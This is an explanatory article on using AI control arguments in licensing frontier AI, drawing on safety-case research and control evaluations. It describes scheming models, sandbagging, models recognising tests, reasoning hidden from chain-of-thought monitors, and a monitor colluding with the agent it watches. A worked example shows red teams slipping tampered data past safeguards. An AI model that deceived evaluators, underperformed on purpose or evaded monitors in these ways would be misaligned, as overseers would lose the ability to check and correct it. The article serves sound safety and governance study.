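# AI Control Arguments in the Licensing of Frontier AI

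## What does a licensing review decide, and what can an applicant argue?

A licensing review is the process by which a regulator decides whether to let a developer go ahead with a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The developer may not go ahead without this permission, called a licence, which usually has conditions attached. Most licensing schemes for frontier AI are still proposals, but they borrow heavily from industries such as nuclear power, where licences are decades old. An applicant can make a control argument, which is the claim that the model could not cause serious harm given the safeguards around it, even if it tried. These safeguards are monitoring, restricted permissions, isolation and human review. A developer would use this argument when it can show neither that the model is too weak to cause serious harm nor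 that the model would refrain from causing it.

### The decisions a licence could cover

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls a run "frontier" if it is larger than any before it and may threaten national or international security. In 2024 that meant roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2, and Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts. Very few companies can pay for such runs, and each manages only one or two a year, so a regulator would have few applications to review. Regulators would prefer to base their scrutiny on what a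 model can do, but often nobody knows that until training is over, so they use the amount of computation as a rough substitute.

A regulator could require permission before a training run starts. Belfield compares this with the approval regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments: the developer would submit evidence about expected capabilities, security and testing plans, and the regulator would refuse if not satisfied. Permission to continue is a separate decision, because testers can examine a model partway through its training. Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), inspectors must approve runs above a set size in writing before they begin, and the treaty's technical body can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities or behaviour.

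Developers usually use a new model inside the company before releasing it, and this internal deployment could need its own licence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes internal deployment, such as using a model to automate AI research, among the decisions that a developer should have to justify. At the last stage, which Belfield calls the release gate, a regulator would review independent test results and could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing the model's release.

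Control arguments depend heavily on how a developer releases the model. A developer can keep monitoring a model it serves from its own computers, but if it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it gives up most of its safeguards and has little left to base a control argument on.

Some people want an international body to make these decisions, or at least to check how states make them, mainly because states are rivals. A government that holds back its own developers wants to know that other governments are doing the same, so *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, combines national limits on training with international verification. Belfield adds that companies would rather meet one standard than a dozen, and proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to set standards, inspect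 facilities and share benefits. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, cite the precedent of governments jointly managing global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious disease. Critics of the nuclear comparison reply that states do not agree on the danger as they did in 1957, when the IAEA was founded, and that software is harder to inspect than uranium. Belfield answers the second objection by pointing to the data centre, which is tangible even if the trained model may not be.

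The idea gained political support in September 2026. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. It asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The heads of major AI firms went to the UN the same week to ask for regulation, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). But Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed, and the call stops well short of giving the new institution power to license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals at a conceptual or early negotiating stage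 and finds that they depend on tools, such as reliable on-chip metering of computation, that do not yet exist in a suitable form.

### The safety case

Whoever conducts the review, the applicant's main document would probably be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective, which defines what counts as safe enough; the scope, which specifies the system and conditions the case covers; the evidence, such as test results and expert judgements; and the argument, which explains why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective. Test results alone are not a safety case, and neither is a list of good practices that the developer followed. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades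 them otherwise.

The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Under that year's Nuclear Installations Act, nobody may install or operate a nuclear installation without a licence, and the standard licence requires its holder to produce an adequate safety case. According to the consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, the operator writes and owns the case and cannot delegate its responsibility for safety. The inspectors judge whether the case satisfies the law by sampling it in proportion to the risk.

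Aviation has a similar practice for air traffic services and aerodromes. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment* (2010) describes a safety case as the usual way to document the risks of a new or altered system. The case must satisfy both the operator and the regulator that the change is "tolerably safe", and the operator keeps revising it from the first concept until the system leaves service.

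Buhl and colleagues propose the same sequence for frontier AI. The developer produces the case, a separate party reviews it, and a decision-maker approves or refuses. A regulator can both review the case and make the decision. Buhl and colleagues prefer this to detailed rules mainly because nobody yet knows which rules would make a frontier model safe, and because developers know far more about their models than regulators do. The drawback is that approval depends on a reviewer's judgement. A weak case may get through, and a regulator that relies on the industry for knowledge may grow too close to it.

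Clymer and colleagues would guard against this by having outside experts write an opposing "risk case", so that the evaluators hear both sides, as in a trial. They cite the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry's author wanted risk cases because safety cases had not directed enough attention to what might fail. Feakins and colleagues object that the proposal gets the history wrong, because the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace the safety case. They add that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Their objection is fair as history, but it does not show that a regulator with little expertise of its own would make worse decisions after hearing an informed opponent.

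Feakins and colleagues' more fundamental criticism is that the AI literature is mostly about whether a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas safety engineers build a case over the whole life of a system. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only a small part of the case. ONR likewise expects a valid safety case at each stage of an installation's life, with the early versions consisting largely of intentions and principles. A licence to start a training run would need a similar early case, since there is no model to test at that point. Unlike a reactor's designers, though, the developers of a frontier model cannot calculate much of its behaviour before they build it, which limits the comparison.

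### How small a risk is small enough?

No safety case can show that the risk is zero, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as a rationale that the probability of catastrophe over a "deployment window" is below a threshold, and offer 0.1% as an illustration. A catastrophe here means something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage that would have been unlikely without the AI system's direct involvement. The window is the period for which the developer may operate the system, after which the regulator has to reassess it, much as aviation and nuclear authorities renew certificates.

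The choice of threshold greatly affects the total risk a regulator accepts. Buhl and colleagues, also as an illustration, use one in ten million per year for an event that kills a thousand people or more. With a one-year window, that is ten thousand times stricter than 0.1%. Suppose ten developers each hold one-year licences for ten years in a row and exactly meet the 0.1% limit every time. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the decade is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With the stricter threshold, it is about one in a hundred thousand. A regulator who considers each application separately could easily approve a total risk that no government would knowingly accept.

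Clymer and colleagues recommend lower probability thresholds for worse outcomes, following the grid that aviation authorities use to rate accidents by severity and likelihood. Under this approach, a 0.1% probability might be tolerable for an accident with dozens of victims but unacceptable for the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

It is unclear whether anyone can measure an AI system against such a figure. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, lists among its open problems how to word the top-level claim of a safety case and how to quantify confidence in the arguments beneath it. Early safety cases will therefore probably argue that a model meets a substitute condition that is supposed to keep the probability low, such as staying below a certain level of skill at cyberattacks.

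### Four ways to argue

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer can make into four categories, which they explain by analogy to the reasons a robber will not steal a diamond.

An applicant can make an inability argument, which claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. To support it, a red team (people, often helped by AI, who play the adversary in a test) lists ways the model or its users might cause a catastrophe, then devises harmless tasks that anyone following those routes would have to be able to do. One of the paper's examples tests whether a model can open an account on an online labour market by itself, which would indicate whether it could earn money and sustain copies of itself on the internet. The developer trains the model on demonstrations of the tasks and checks whether it still fails. This step, called elicitation,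 is meant to draw out the model's full ability, so that a poor result reflects inability rather than underperformance. Because testers will miss some routes and users will find new tricks, the developer should also show a margin of safety, meaning a comfortable gap between what the model managed and what the harm would require.

In a control argument, the applicant concedes that the model might do great damage if it were unconstrained, but claims that the safeguards prevent it. The applicant also makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that some models and some users will pursue their best strategy for causing a catastrophe. The argument is therefore meant to hold even for a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, whether or not it hides them. It also depends heavily on other premises, including that the model's weights are secure against theft.

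An applicant can argue that its model would not cause the harm even if it could. Clymer and colleagues call this kind of argument a trustworthiness argument, but the more common name is an alignment argument. The evidence for it is the model's good behaviour across a wide range of tests. But real use differs from testing, and some rare input may set off behaviour that no tester ever saw. Worse, a model that was only pretending to share its developer's aims would also behave well in tests while it waited for an opportunity.

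In the last version, the head of the security service says that the diamond is safe, and the owner takes their word for it. A deference argument relies on AI advisers that judge other AI systems at least as well as human experts do. The developer must first show that the advisers are trustworthy, so this kind of argument depends on a successful alignment argument about a different model.

Clymer and colleagues expect that as models grow more powerful, developers will rely roughly first on inability arguments, then on control, then on alignment, and eventually on deference. The stages can overlap, so a single application might claim inability for biological weapons and control for the theft of a model's weights. Clymer and colleagues combine both kinds of argument in a rule that a model is probably safe if it cannot replicate on its own, or if its weights are secure and its developer monitors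 its actions well enough.

### Why control matters now

The first stage is ending. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues wrote that current systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe in any environment they might plausibly reach, such as an unmonitored server they had escaped to. The leaders' call of September 2026 describes capable systems that have circumvented the safeguards of tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Unauthorised access is far less serious than thousands of deaths, and an inability argument may still work for particular harms. But it cannot last as a general defence because, as Clymer and colleagues noted, a model able to do half of the economy's cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities on the red team's list.

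Alignment arguments cannot yet replace control arguments. Buhl and colleagues point out that a model may change its behaviour to pass an evaluation, which undermines evaluation results, the most obvious evidence. They add that developers do not understand the inner workings of their models well enough to offer better evidence. The AI Security Institute's researchers concede that nobody can yet write a "full and correct" safety case for a frontier system.

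A control argument is attractive in this position because the regulator does not have to determine the model's goals. It has to judge whether a set of safeguards would hold against a capable opponent, which people can at least try to test. However, Buhl and colleagues place control, along with alignment, among the arguments that lack established methods and have not been tried in the real world, and they add that the stakes will be higher by the time anyone has to depend on them. The incidents in the leaders' call can also be used both for and against a control argument, since some of those systems got around safeguards. If a developer can no longer argue inability and cannot yet show alignment, a regulator who rejects the control argument has no basis for granting a licence. Buhl and colleagues accept that result, holding that a developer should not deploy a sufficiently advanced system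 at all until it can produce an adequate safety case for it.

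## What exactly does a control argument claim?

In a control argument, the applicant concedes that a model has the means and motive to cause harm but denies that it has the opportunity. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) sorts the evidence about a misbehaving model into these three categories and holds that harm requires all three. An applicant who argues inability denies that the model has the means, and one who argues alignment denies that it has the motive.

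Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, a paper led by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, express a similar idea as a product of probabilities. Their subject is scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend:

P(harm from scheming) = P(model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(harm results, if it does)

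An applicant who makes a control argument can assume the first two terms are 1 and address only the last. This is convenient when nobody can measure a model's aims, but the last term must then be very small by itself.

### The premises

Clymer and colleagues build the argument from several premises, all of which must hold. The applicant begins by naming the outcomes it rules out. "The model will not cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test, so Clymer and colleagues break it down into more specific claims, such as that the model's weights will not leave the company's servers. The argument does not cover any outcome missing from the list, however good the safeguards are. Vaguely defined outcomes cause similar problems. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that ruled out "severe harm" without defining it. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's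 Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the outside reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A regulator who assumed a lower threshold would have thought the safety case ruled out more harms than the reviewers did.

The model's weights must be secure, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards. Delaney and colleagues add that the thief could also train away the safety measures inside the model. Balesni and colleagues extend the premise to tampering and to the theft of key insights needed to reproduce the system. Whether human thieves succeed depends mainly on the company's security and on who wants to break it. Balesni and colleagues expect capable attackers, including nation states, to become more interested as the model's abilities grow. If this premise fails, the control argument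 does not cover the stolen copy, even if every safeguard at the company works.

The restrictions must also be in force wherever the developer runs the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) assumes that a leading developer has some combination of weight security, automated monitoring, human review of the code its models write, and restricted execution, but warns that not every developer has all of these. It also treats reliance on any control that outsiders cannot verify as something to disclose. If a team at the company runs the model outside the monitored system, the argument does not cover that team's work.

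Clymer and colleagues class some models and people as untrustworthy and assume that these opponents pursue their best strategy. They assume that the rest do their jobs. If a model classed as untrustworthy turns out to be well behaved, the applicant has merely been too cautious. Misplaced trust is more dangerous, because the argument fails if the applicant has relied on a monitor, a reviewer or an employee who is working against it.

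The applicant then has to show that the untrustworthy model fails anyway. The evidence comes from a red team that plays the model's part, so the argument assumes that the red team can find any strategy the model could. If the red team misses one, the tests understate the risk. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) warns that this assumption becomes hard to defend once a model's abilities are comparable to those of human experts.

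Clymer and colleagues also explain how to turn test results into a probability. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, is detected with probability c, and otherwise fails unnoticed, and that the developer shuts everything down at the first detection. The model can try again after an unnoticed failure, so its chance of succeeding before being caught is s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s / (s + c). This formula treats the attempts as independent. Clymer and colleagues point out that they are not, because a model that fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards, so they would give the model some practice attempts before measuring s. The formula also depends on the shutdown, since detection lowers the risk much less if the developer leaves the model running while investigating.

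Finally, the premises have to stay true until the licence runs out. Balesni and colleagues expect human reviewers to become less vigilant after long periods without an incident, and researchers may discover new attacks or flaws in the safeguards. The model may also learn how its developer controls it. Balesni and colleagues recommend regular simulated attacks, partly to keep the reviewers alert.

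*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to a fictional robotics company that uses an AI agent to write its robots' code. The safety claim lasts three months. If the company adopts a new version of the model within that time, the agent may not merge code until the company has validated the new set-up. Without a rule like this, a licence could stay in force after the argument for it had lapsed.

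### Kinds of safeguard

Isolation is the simplest safeguard. The developer cuts the model off from the outside world except for a few closely watched channels. In the extreme case, the model runs on disconnected machines and communicates only with a few trusted developers. The applicant then has to show only that the model cannot do serious harm through those channels. Isolation also makes the model less useful. Clymer and colleagues judge that an isolated model could not automate half of all cognitive work, because most such work requires interacting with the world. A developer with commercial reasons to deploy a model will want to open more channels, and the safety case has to cover each of them.

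A developer can also limit the model's permissions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of stopping a model from operating industrial equipment, reaching outside networks or using any tool that is not on an approved list. Claims like these are easy to state and fairly easy to check. But a missing permission prevents only the harms that require it, and the model needs some permissions to do its job. The robotics company's agent, for example, has to write code, which is also what it would use to do damage.

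Monitoring covers the actions that the permissions still allow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes monitors on a model's inputs, outputs, internal computations and written reasoning. Clymer and colleagues distinguish between blocking a dangerous action before it happens and letting the model act, then shutting it down if the action was bad. Shutting the model down afterwards need not delay ordinary work, but it cannot prevent harm that is complete before anyone can react. Barrett and colleagues list several serious unresolved doubts about their own example, including that an AI system may act faster than its overseers can respond.

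Many current models reason in ordinary language before answering, so a monitor can look for a dangerous plan in that reasoning before the model acts on it. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, builds a two-part argument on this. The applicant shows that the model cannot cause the harm without writing its reasoning down, and that the monitor will catch any dangerous reasoning the model writes down. The first part is an inability argument about the model when it cannot reason in writing. To support it, the developer blocks written reasoning and tests what the model can still do.

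Schulz's approach is attractive partly because it requires only that the model cannot plan this particular harm without leaving a readable trace in its written reasoning. That reasoning does not have to be a complete or honest account of how the model reached its answer. The approach fails if a model learns to reason without words, or in words whose real meaning a reader cannot recover. Developers can cause this themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which training a model on a monitor's scores made its written reasoning less reliable. Schulz also accepts that a separate argument is needed for any route to catastrophe that requires no written planning.

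Developers can combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. This works only if the safeguards do not all fail for the same reason. Barrett and colleagues assume no such shared weakness when they claim that protection is sufficient, and they list this assumption as another serious and unresolved doubt about their case.

### How it differs from an inability argument

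The evidence for control looks much like the evidence for inability, except that in a control argument the red team tests the model with the safeguards in place. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies to build a typology of safety cases, therefore put both under "capability-limited" claims. They call a claim control-based if the limit comes from the system around the model, and intrinsic if it comes from the model itself.

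In their examples, the intrinsic argument is that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The control argument is that the system can cause serious harm but is restricted from using those capabilities. The applicant must also argue that nobody will steal the system's weights or modify it so that it can use them. Unlike the control argument, a sound intrinsic argument still holds if the weights are stolen or the system is given new permissions. A regulator who accepts a control argument is therefore licensing a model in one setting. If the developer later gives the model internet access, the argument no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

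Developers can easily misjudge which kind of argument they have. Google DeepMind presented its Gemini 2.5 Pro case as an inability argument, but Barrett and colleagues argue that it was in effect a control argument, because it assumed the oversight that existed inside Google. The robotics company in their paper therefore could not rely on the case, since a customer who buys access to the model does not get Google's oversight with it.

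The typology is less helpful for separating control from alignment. Lee and colleagues count trained refusal as an intrinsic limit, alongside missing knowledge. But a model can often do what it refuses to do, and in Clymer and colleagues' scheme its good behaviour would be evidence for an alignment argument. A regulator should distinguish trained refusal from missing knowledge, because a user may overcome a refusal through persuasion, which cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

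### Trusting the monitor

A control argument seems to spare the applicant from showing that the model is weak or that its aims are good. But something has to monitor the model, and a frontier model may take far more actions than people could realistically check. In Clymer and colleagues' basic example, a second AI model, the watchdog, monitors the first. They treat the first model and its users as hostile and the watchdog as reliable, and they say that the applicant must justify relying on the watchdog with an alignment argument. In this version, the applicant has to judge the watchdog's aims instead of the first model's.

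Balesni and colleagues avoid this by using a monitor that is too weak to scheme. They count a model as trusted if it fails tests of the reasoning that scheming would require, so the applicant relies on an inability argument about the monitor. But a weak monitor may not understand what a stronger model is doing. They illustrate this with a hypothetical system and hypothetical test results, and try to argue that the system is safe by inability, then by control, and then with support from alignment.

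### One system, argued three ways

In the example, an AI company wants to use an agent internally for a year to prepare the data on which the company trains specialised models for its business partners. The agent can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. It can run code in a closed environment and read the company's code and internal messages, but it has no unrestricted internet access. The company worries that the agent might tamper with the data so that a partner's model later misdirects payments.

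The company first tries to argue that the agent cannot scheme. It trains the underlying model on half of a set of scheming tests, to draw out its full ability, and then tests it on the other half. The model does well on most of the tests in which its scheming would be visible, and shows a basic ability to disguise its scheming reasoning. The argument fails because nobody will be watching the agent's reasoning all the time.

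The company then tries to argue that the agent could not do the harm even if it schemed. The model triggers many of the tests for dangerous abilities, and when the company simulates the planned use and instructs the agent to tamper with the data, the agent succeeds about half the time. This argument fails too, so the company turns to control.

One team designs the safeguards, a red team attacks them, and a judge decides whether each attack is fair and whether the safeguards have held. The designers start with a weaker, trusted model as the monitor and send the most suspicious 0.5% of outputs to human reviewers. The red team shows that this monitor often misses subtle harm. The designers then replace it with a copy of the agent's own model, which is much better at detecting harm but might collude with the agent. The red team, now acting as both models, gets tampered data past the safeguards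 in a significant fraction of cases.

In the third round the designers add probes, simple classifiers that read the agent's internal activity for signs of a malicious action. The combined monitor now misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags, so about 1.5% (1% + 0.5% × 99%) go undetected. Half of the undetected attacks fail because the agent makes mistakes, which leaves a success rate of about 0.75%. The judge accepts that rate for this threat.

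The third round is less pessimistic than it looks, because Balesni and colleagues do not let the red team train the agent against the probes. They think this would make the test too harsh and perhaps impossible for the designers to pass. The company relies instead on separate tests suggesting that the probes work in unfamiliar conditions and that the agent cannot deliberately evade them. The control argument began by assuming that the agent is a determined opponent, but it now depends partly on an inability argument about that agent. Balesni and colleagues add that nobody had yet validated such probes in the way their example requires.

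Even if the probes work, the argument depends on other unproven assumptions. The red team's attacks must be as capable as a real misaligned agent's would be, and the agent must not become significantly more capable during the year. The argument covers only tampering with data, so the company would need further arguments for every other serious harm the agent might do.

For extra support, the company tests the agent's alignment. It puts the agent in 1,000 realistic situations that would tempt a misaligned model to seize resources or disable oversight, and the agent acts safely in 99.9% of them. Probes for faked good behaviour raise some false alarms, but none after the company removes their cause and repeats the tests. Yet the agent may have recognised the situations as tests or judged that the opportunities were not worth the risk. It might also misbehave very rarely. An agent that misbehaved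 at one opportunity in ten thousand would have about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Balesni and colleagues therefore use alignment evidence only in a supporting role.

A control argument therefore requires evidence of inability, but not evidence that the model under review is aligned, or even that the monitor is aligned if a weak monitor is good enough. In this example, some of the inability evidence the company needed was about the agent itself.

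Whether a regulator can ignore the agent's aims also depends on how low the final number is. The 0.75% is the chance of harm if the agent tries. Under Clymer and colleagues' formula, the figure hardly changes if a single agent keeps trying until someone catches it. But they warn that many AI systems might act at once, before the developer can respond. If a hundred agents each made one independent attempt at an irreversible harm with these odds, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9925¹⁰⁰, or about 53%.

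Even for one agent, 0.75% is more than seven times the 0.1% limit on catastrophes that Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration. A regulator might tolerate that risk for misdirected payments. To meet the limit for a catastrophe, the regulator would have to demand better safeguards or conclude that the chance of the agent trying at all is below about 13%, which is a judgement about the agent's aims.

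## How can tests with stand-in models support the claim?

A control argument depends on the claim that the safeguards would hold if the model attacked them. The main evidence for this is a control evaluation, in which testers deliberately turn a model against the safeguards. A reviewer would learn little from the simpler test of asking the licensed model to misbehave, because that model might not seriously attack the safeguards. A well-behaved model might refuse, but that is evidence about its aims, which the applicant has promised not to rely on. A misaligned model might fail on purpose, since a developer who sees only weak attacks is likely to relax the restrictions.

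### The stand-in and its harmless target

The red team therefore supplies the hostile intent itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind would do this. A human red team takes control of every model in the set-up that the developer does not trust, and tries to bring about an unsafe result despite the safeguards. It can instruct or train a model to attack, producing a stand-in that behaves as a misaligned model might. If the product is a coding assistant, for example, the stand-in tries to slip flaws into the software it writes, and a second team tries to catch them.

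Testers cannot let a stand-in do real damage, so they give it a harmless proxy task, as Clymer and colleagues also recommend for tests of inability. To test whether a model could steal its own weights, for example, they might have the stand-in try to move a worthless file of the same size off the same server. If the proxy task is harder than causing the real harm, or different from it, the stand-in's failure is no evidence that it would also fail to cause the harm.

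Some harms are hard to imitate in tests. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* proposes adapting control evaluations to models that might bribe or blackmail employees for access, but the reactions of an employee who knows that nothing is at stake are a poor guide to how they would react to real blackmail.

If the stand-in fails, the applicant wants the reviewer to conclude that the licensed model would fail too. The reviewer can accept this only if the stand-in is at least as capable as the licensed model, the red team used it well, the test resembled real use, and neither the testers nor the model left any ability unused. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats a failed attack as negative evidence, which it says deserves trust only if there are positive reasons to think the search was reliable, such as a capable red team with good incentives.

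A successful attack needs less support than a failed one, which is why Shah and colleagues think stress tests are better at exposing weaknesses than at guaranteeing safety. But a successful attack can still mislead if the red team had advantages that no real model would have.

### Is the red team a good enough opponent?

Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that a red team is better at defeating safeguards than the model it represents, but they give reasons to think it currently is. The red team can try again after a failed attack, while a real model that fails will probably be caught. The red team may also know the company's security procedures, and it can use search engines and weaker, trusted AI systems. Shah and colleagues would add to these advantages. In tests against human attackers, for instance, they suggest telling the red team everything about the safeguards or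 making the system easier to attack.

Giving the red team extra advantages does not help if it has not thought of the right kind of attack. Shah and colleagues cite defences presented at a machine-learning conference in 2018 that were meant to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers. Within months, another team devised better attacks that completely defeated six of the seven defences it examined and partly defeated the seventh, so a reviewer who had approved those defences on the earlier evidence would have been wrong about all seven.

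The red team must also want to succeed. Its members may prefer not to find a serious flaw if they work for the developer and finding one would delay the product. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying members more for finding worse flaws, not giving them stock options, and bringing in outsiders. They consider how to create the right incentives an open problem.

A reviewer can partly measure how good a red team is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a failed attack is informative only if the same team would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system and failed against a safe one. Suppose a red team breaks bad safeguards in 90% of its campaigns and good ones in 10%. A failed campaign is nine times as likely with good safeguards as with bad ones (90% against 10%). If a second team breaks bad safeguards just as often but good ones in 85%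 of its campaigns, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely (15% against 10%). Five failed campaigns in a row by the second team would be weaker evidence of good safeguards than one by the first, because 1.5⁵ is about 7.6.

To estimate the 90% figure, testers need a positive control. Kaur's is a reference model that certainly has the dangerous ability. The equivalent in a control evaluation would be to give the red team safeguards with a known weakness and measure how often it finds that weakness. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish the success rates against them. Without that rate, a reviewer cannot tell whether a red team failed because the safeguards were strong or because the team was weak.

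### Hidden ability

The easiest way to make a stand-in as capable as the licensed model is to build it from that model. But the model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and the safeguards would then be tested against a weaker model than they would face in real use. Balesni and colleagues say a developer could address this by showing that the model is incapable of sandbagging, monitoring it for signs that it intends to sandbag, or training it out of the behaviour with demonstrations of the same kind of task as the test.

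In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a test with stand-in models. The stand-ins imitated a model that hides its ability, not one that attacks safeguards. A red team made five models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave models odd habits to confuse the investigators.

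A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

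This result is more encouraging for a control evaluation than the investigators' score suggests. The reviewer needs to know only that the stand-in built from the model is performing at its full ability, not whether the model was sandbagging. But the result may not carry over to a real misaligned model. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms for its own reasons. Their tests also had clear right answers, and training on tasks where the models were not sandbagging did not help with the tasks where they were.

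Attacking a set of safeguards is a long, open-ended task. Balesni and colleagues note that over many steps a model may drift away from its training examples, detect the difference and start underperforming again. The examples must also come from someone at least as able as the model at its best. Such examples are easy to get for quiz questions, but for an attack on safeguards the developer would need a demonstrator who is already as good an attacker as the model. The reviewer doubts whether the red team is that good.

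Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator because it strengthens whatever successful behaviour the model produces by itself. But Shah and colleagues explain that a sandbagging model could defeat this method by never trying anything that would succeed. They recommend comparing several elicitation methods and looking for dangerous abilities that fail to grow as expected from one model to the next. These checks make successful sandbagging less likely, but none rules it out, so a large safety margin is still valuable.

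### Models that recognise tests

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell a test from real use, and current models are fairly good at this. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked the models several questions about whether each record came from a test, and turned the answers into a score. When a random test record was compared with a random real one, the test record was scored as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model did better than its older ones.

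Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models would notice without prompting, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to notice one on its own. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when their written reasoning showed suspicion of a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, acted unsafely 24% of the time with suspicion and 39% without.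 This is only a correlation, and in one case a model suspected a test, reasoned that refusing might be the right answer, and still acted unsafely.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A reviewer should at least distinguish a model that can identify a test when asked from one that behaves differently because of it.

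Control evaluations are less exposed than alignment tests to the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. An alignment test depends on the model believing that a temptation is real. In a control evaluation, the red team has ordered or trained the stand-in to attack, so recognizing the test matters little unless it leads the stand-in to hold back. Recognition can also matter if one of the safeguards is itself a model, because that model might behave differently in real use.

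Developers can check how realistic their tests seem to a model. Beam's developer compared how often the model mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and during real use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the rates were similar except in tests of whether users could talk the model out of its rules. This check is useful for finding obviously artificial tests, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

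A test can also differ from real use in ways unrelated to the model's suspicions, such as the tools available or the length of the task. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, an outside review of Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, concludes that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in deployment.

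*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which tests groups of AI agents under different rules, recommends repeating the whole procedure for each new deployment instead of reusing the old numbers. For a licence, this would mean testing the safeguards in the configuration the developer will use, with the same tools and permissions.

### A monitor on the model's side

In Shah and colleagues' account of a control safety case, the developer must ensure that everything the model produces is safe. The most direct way is to have a monitor check every output. In 2025 they thought that humans could usually recognise an unsafe output, so the main difficulty was the number of outputs to check. AI monitors can handle the volume, but a misaligned monitor could collude with the model by not reporting the model's bad actions.

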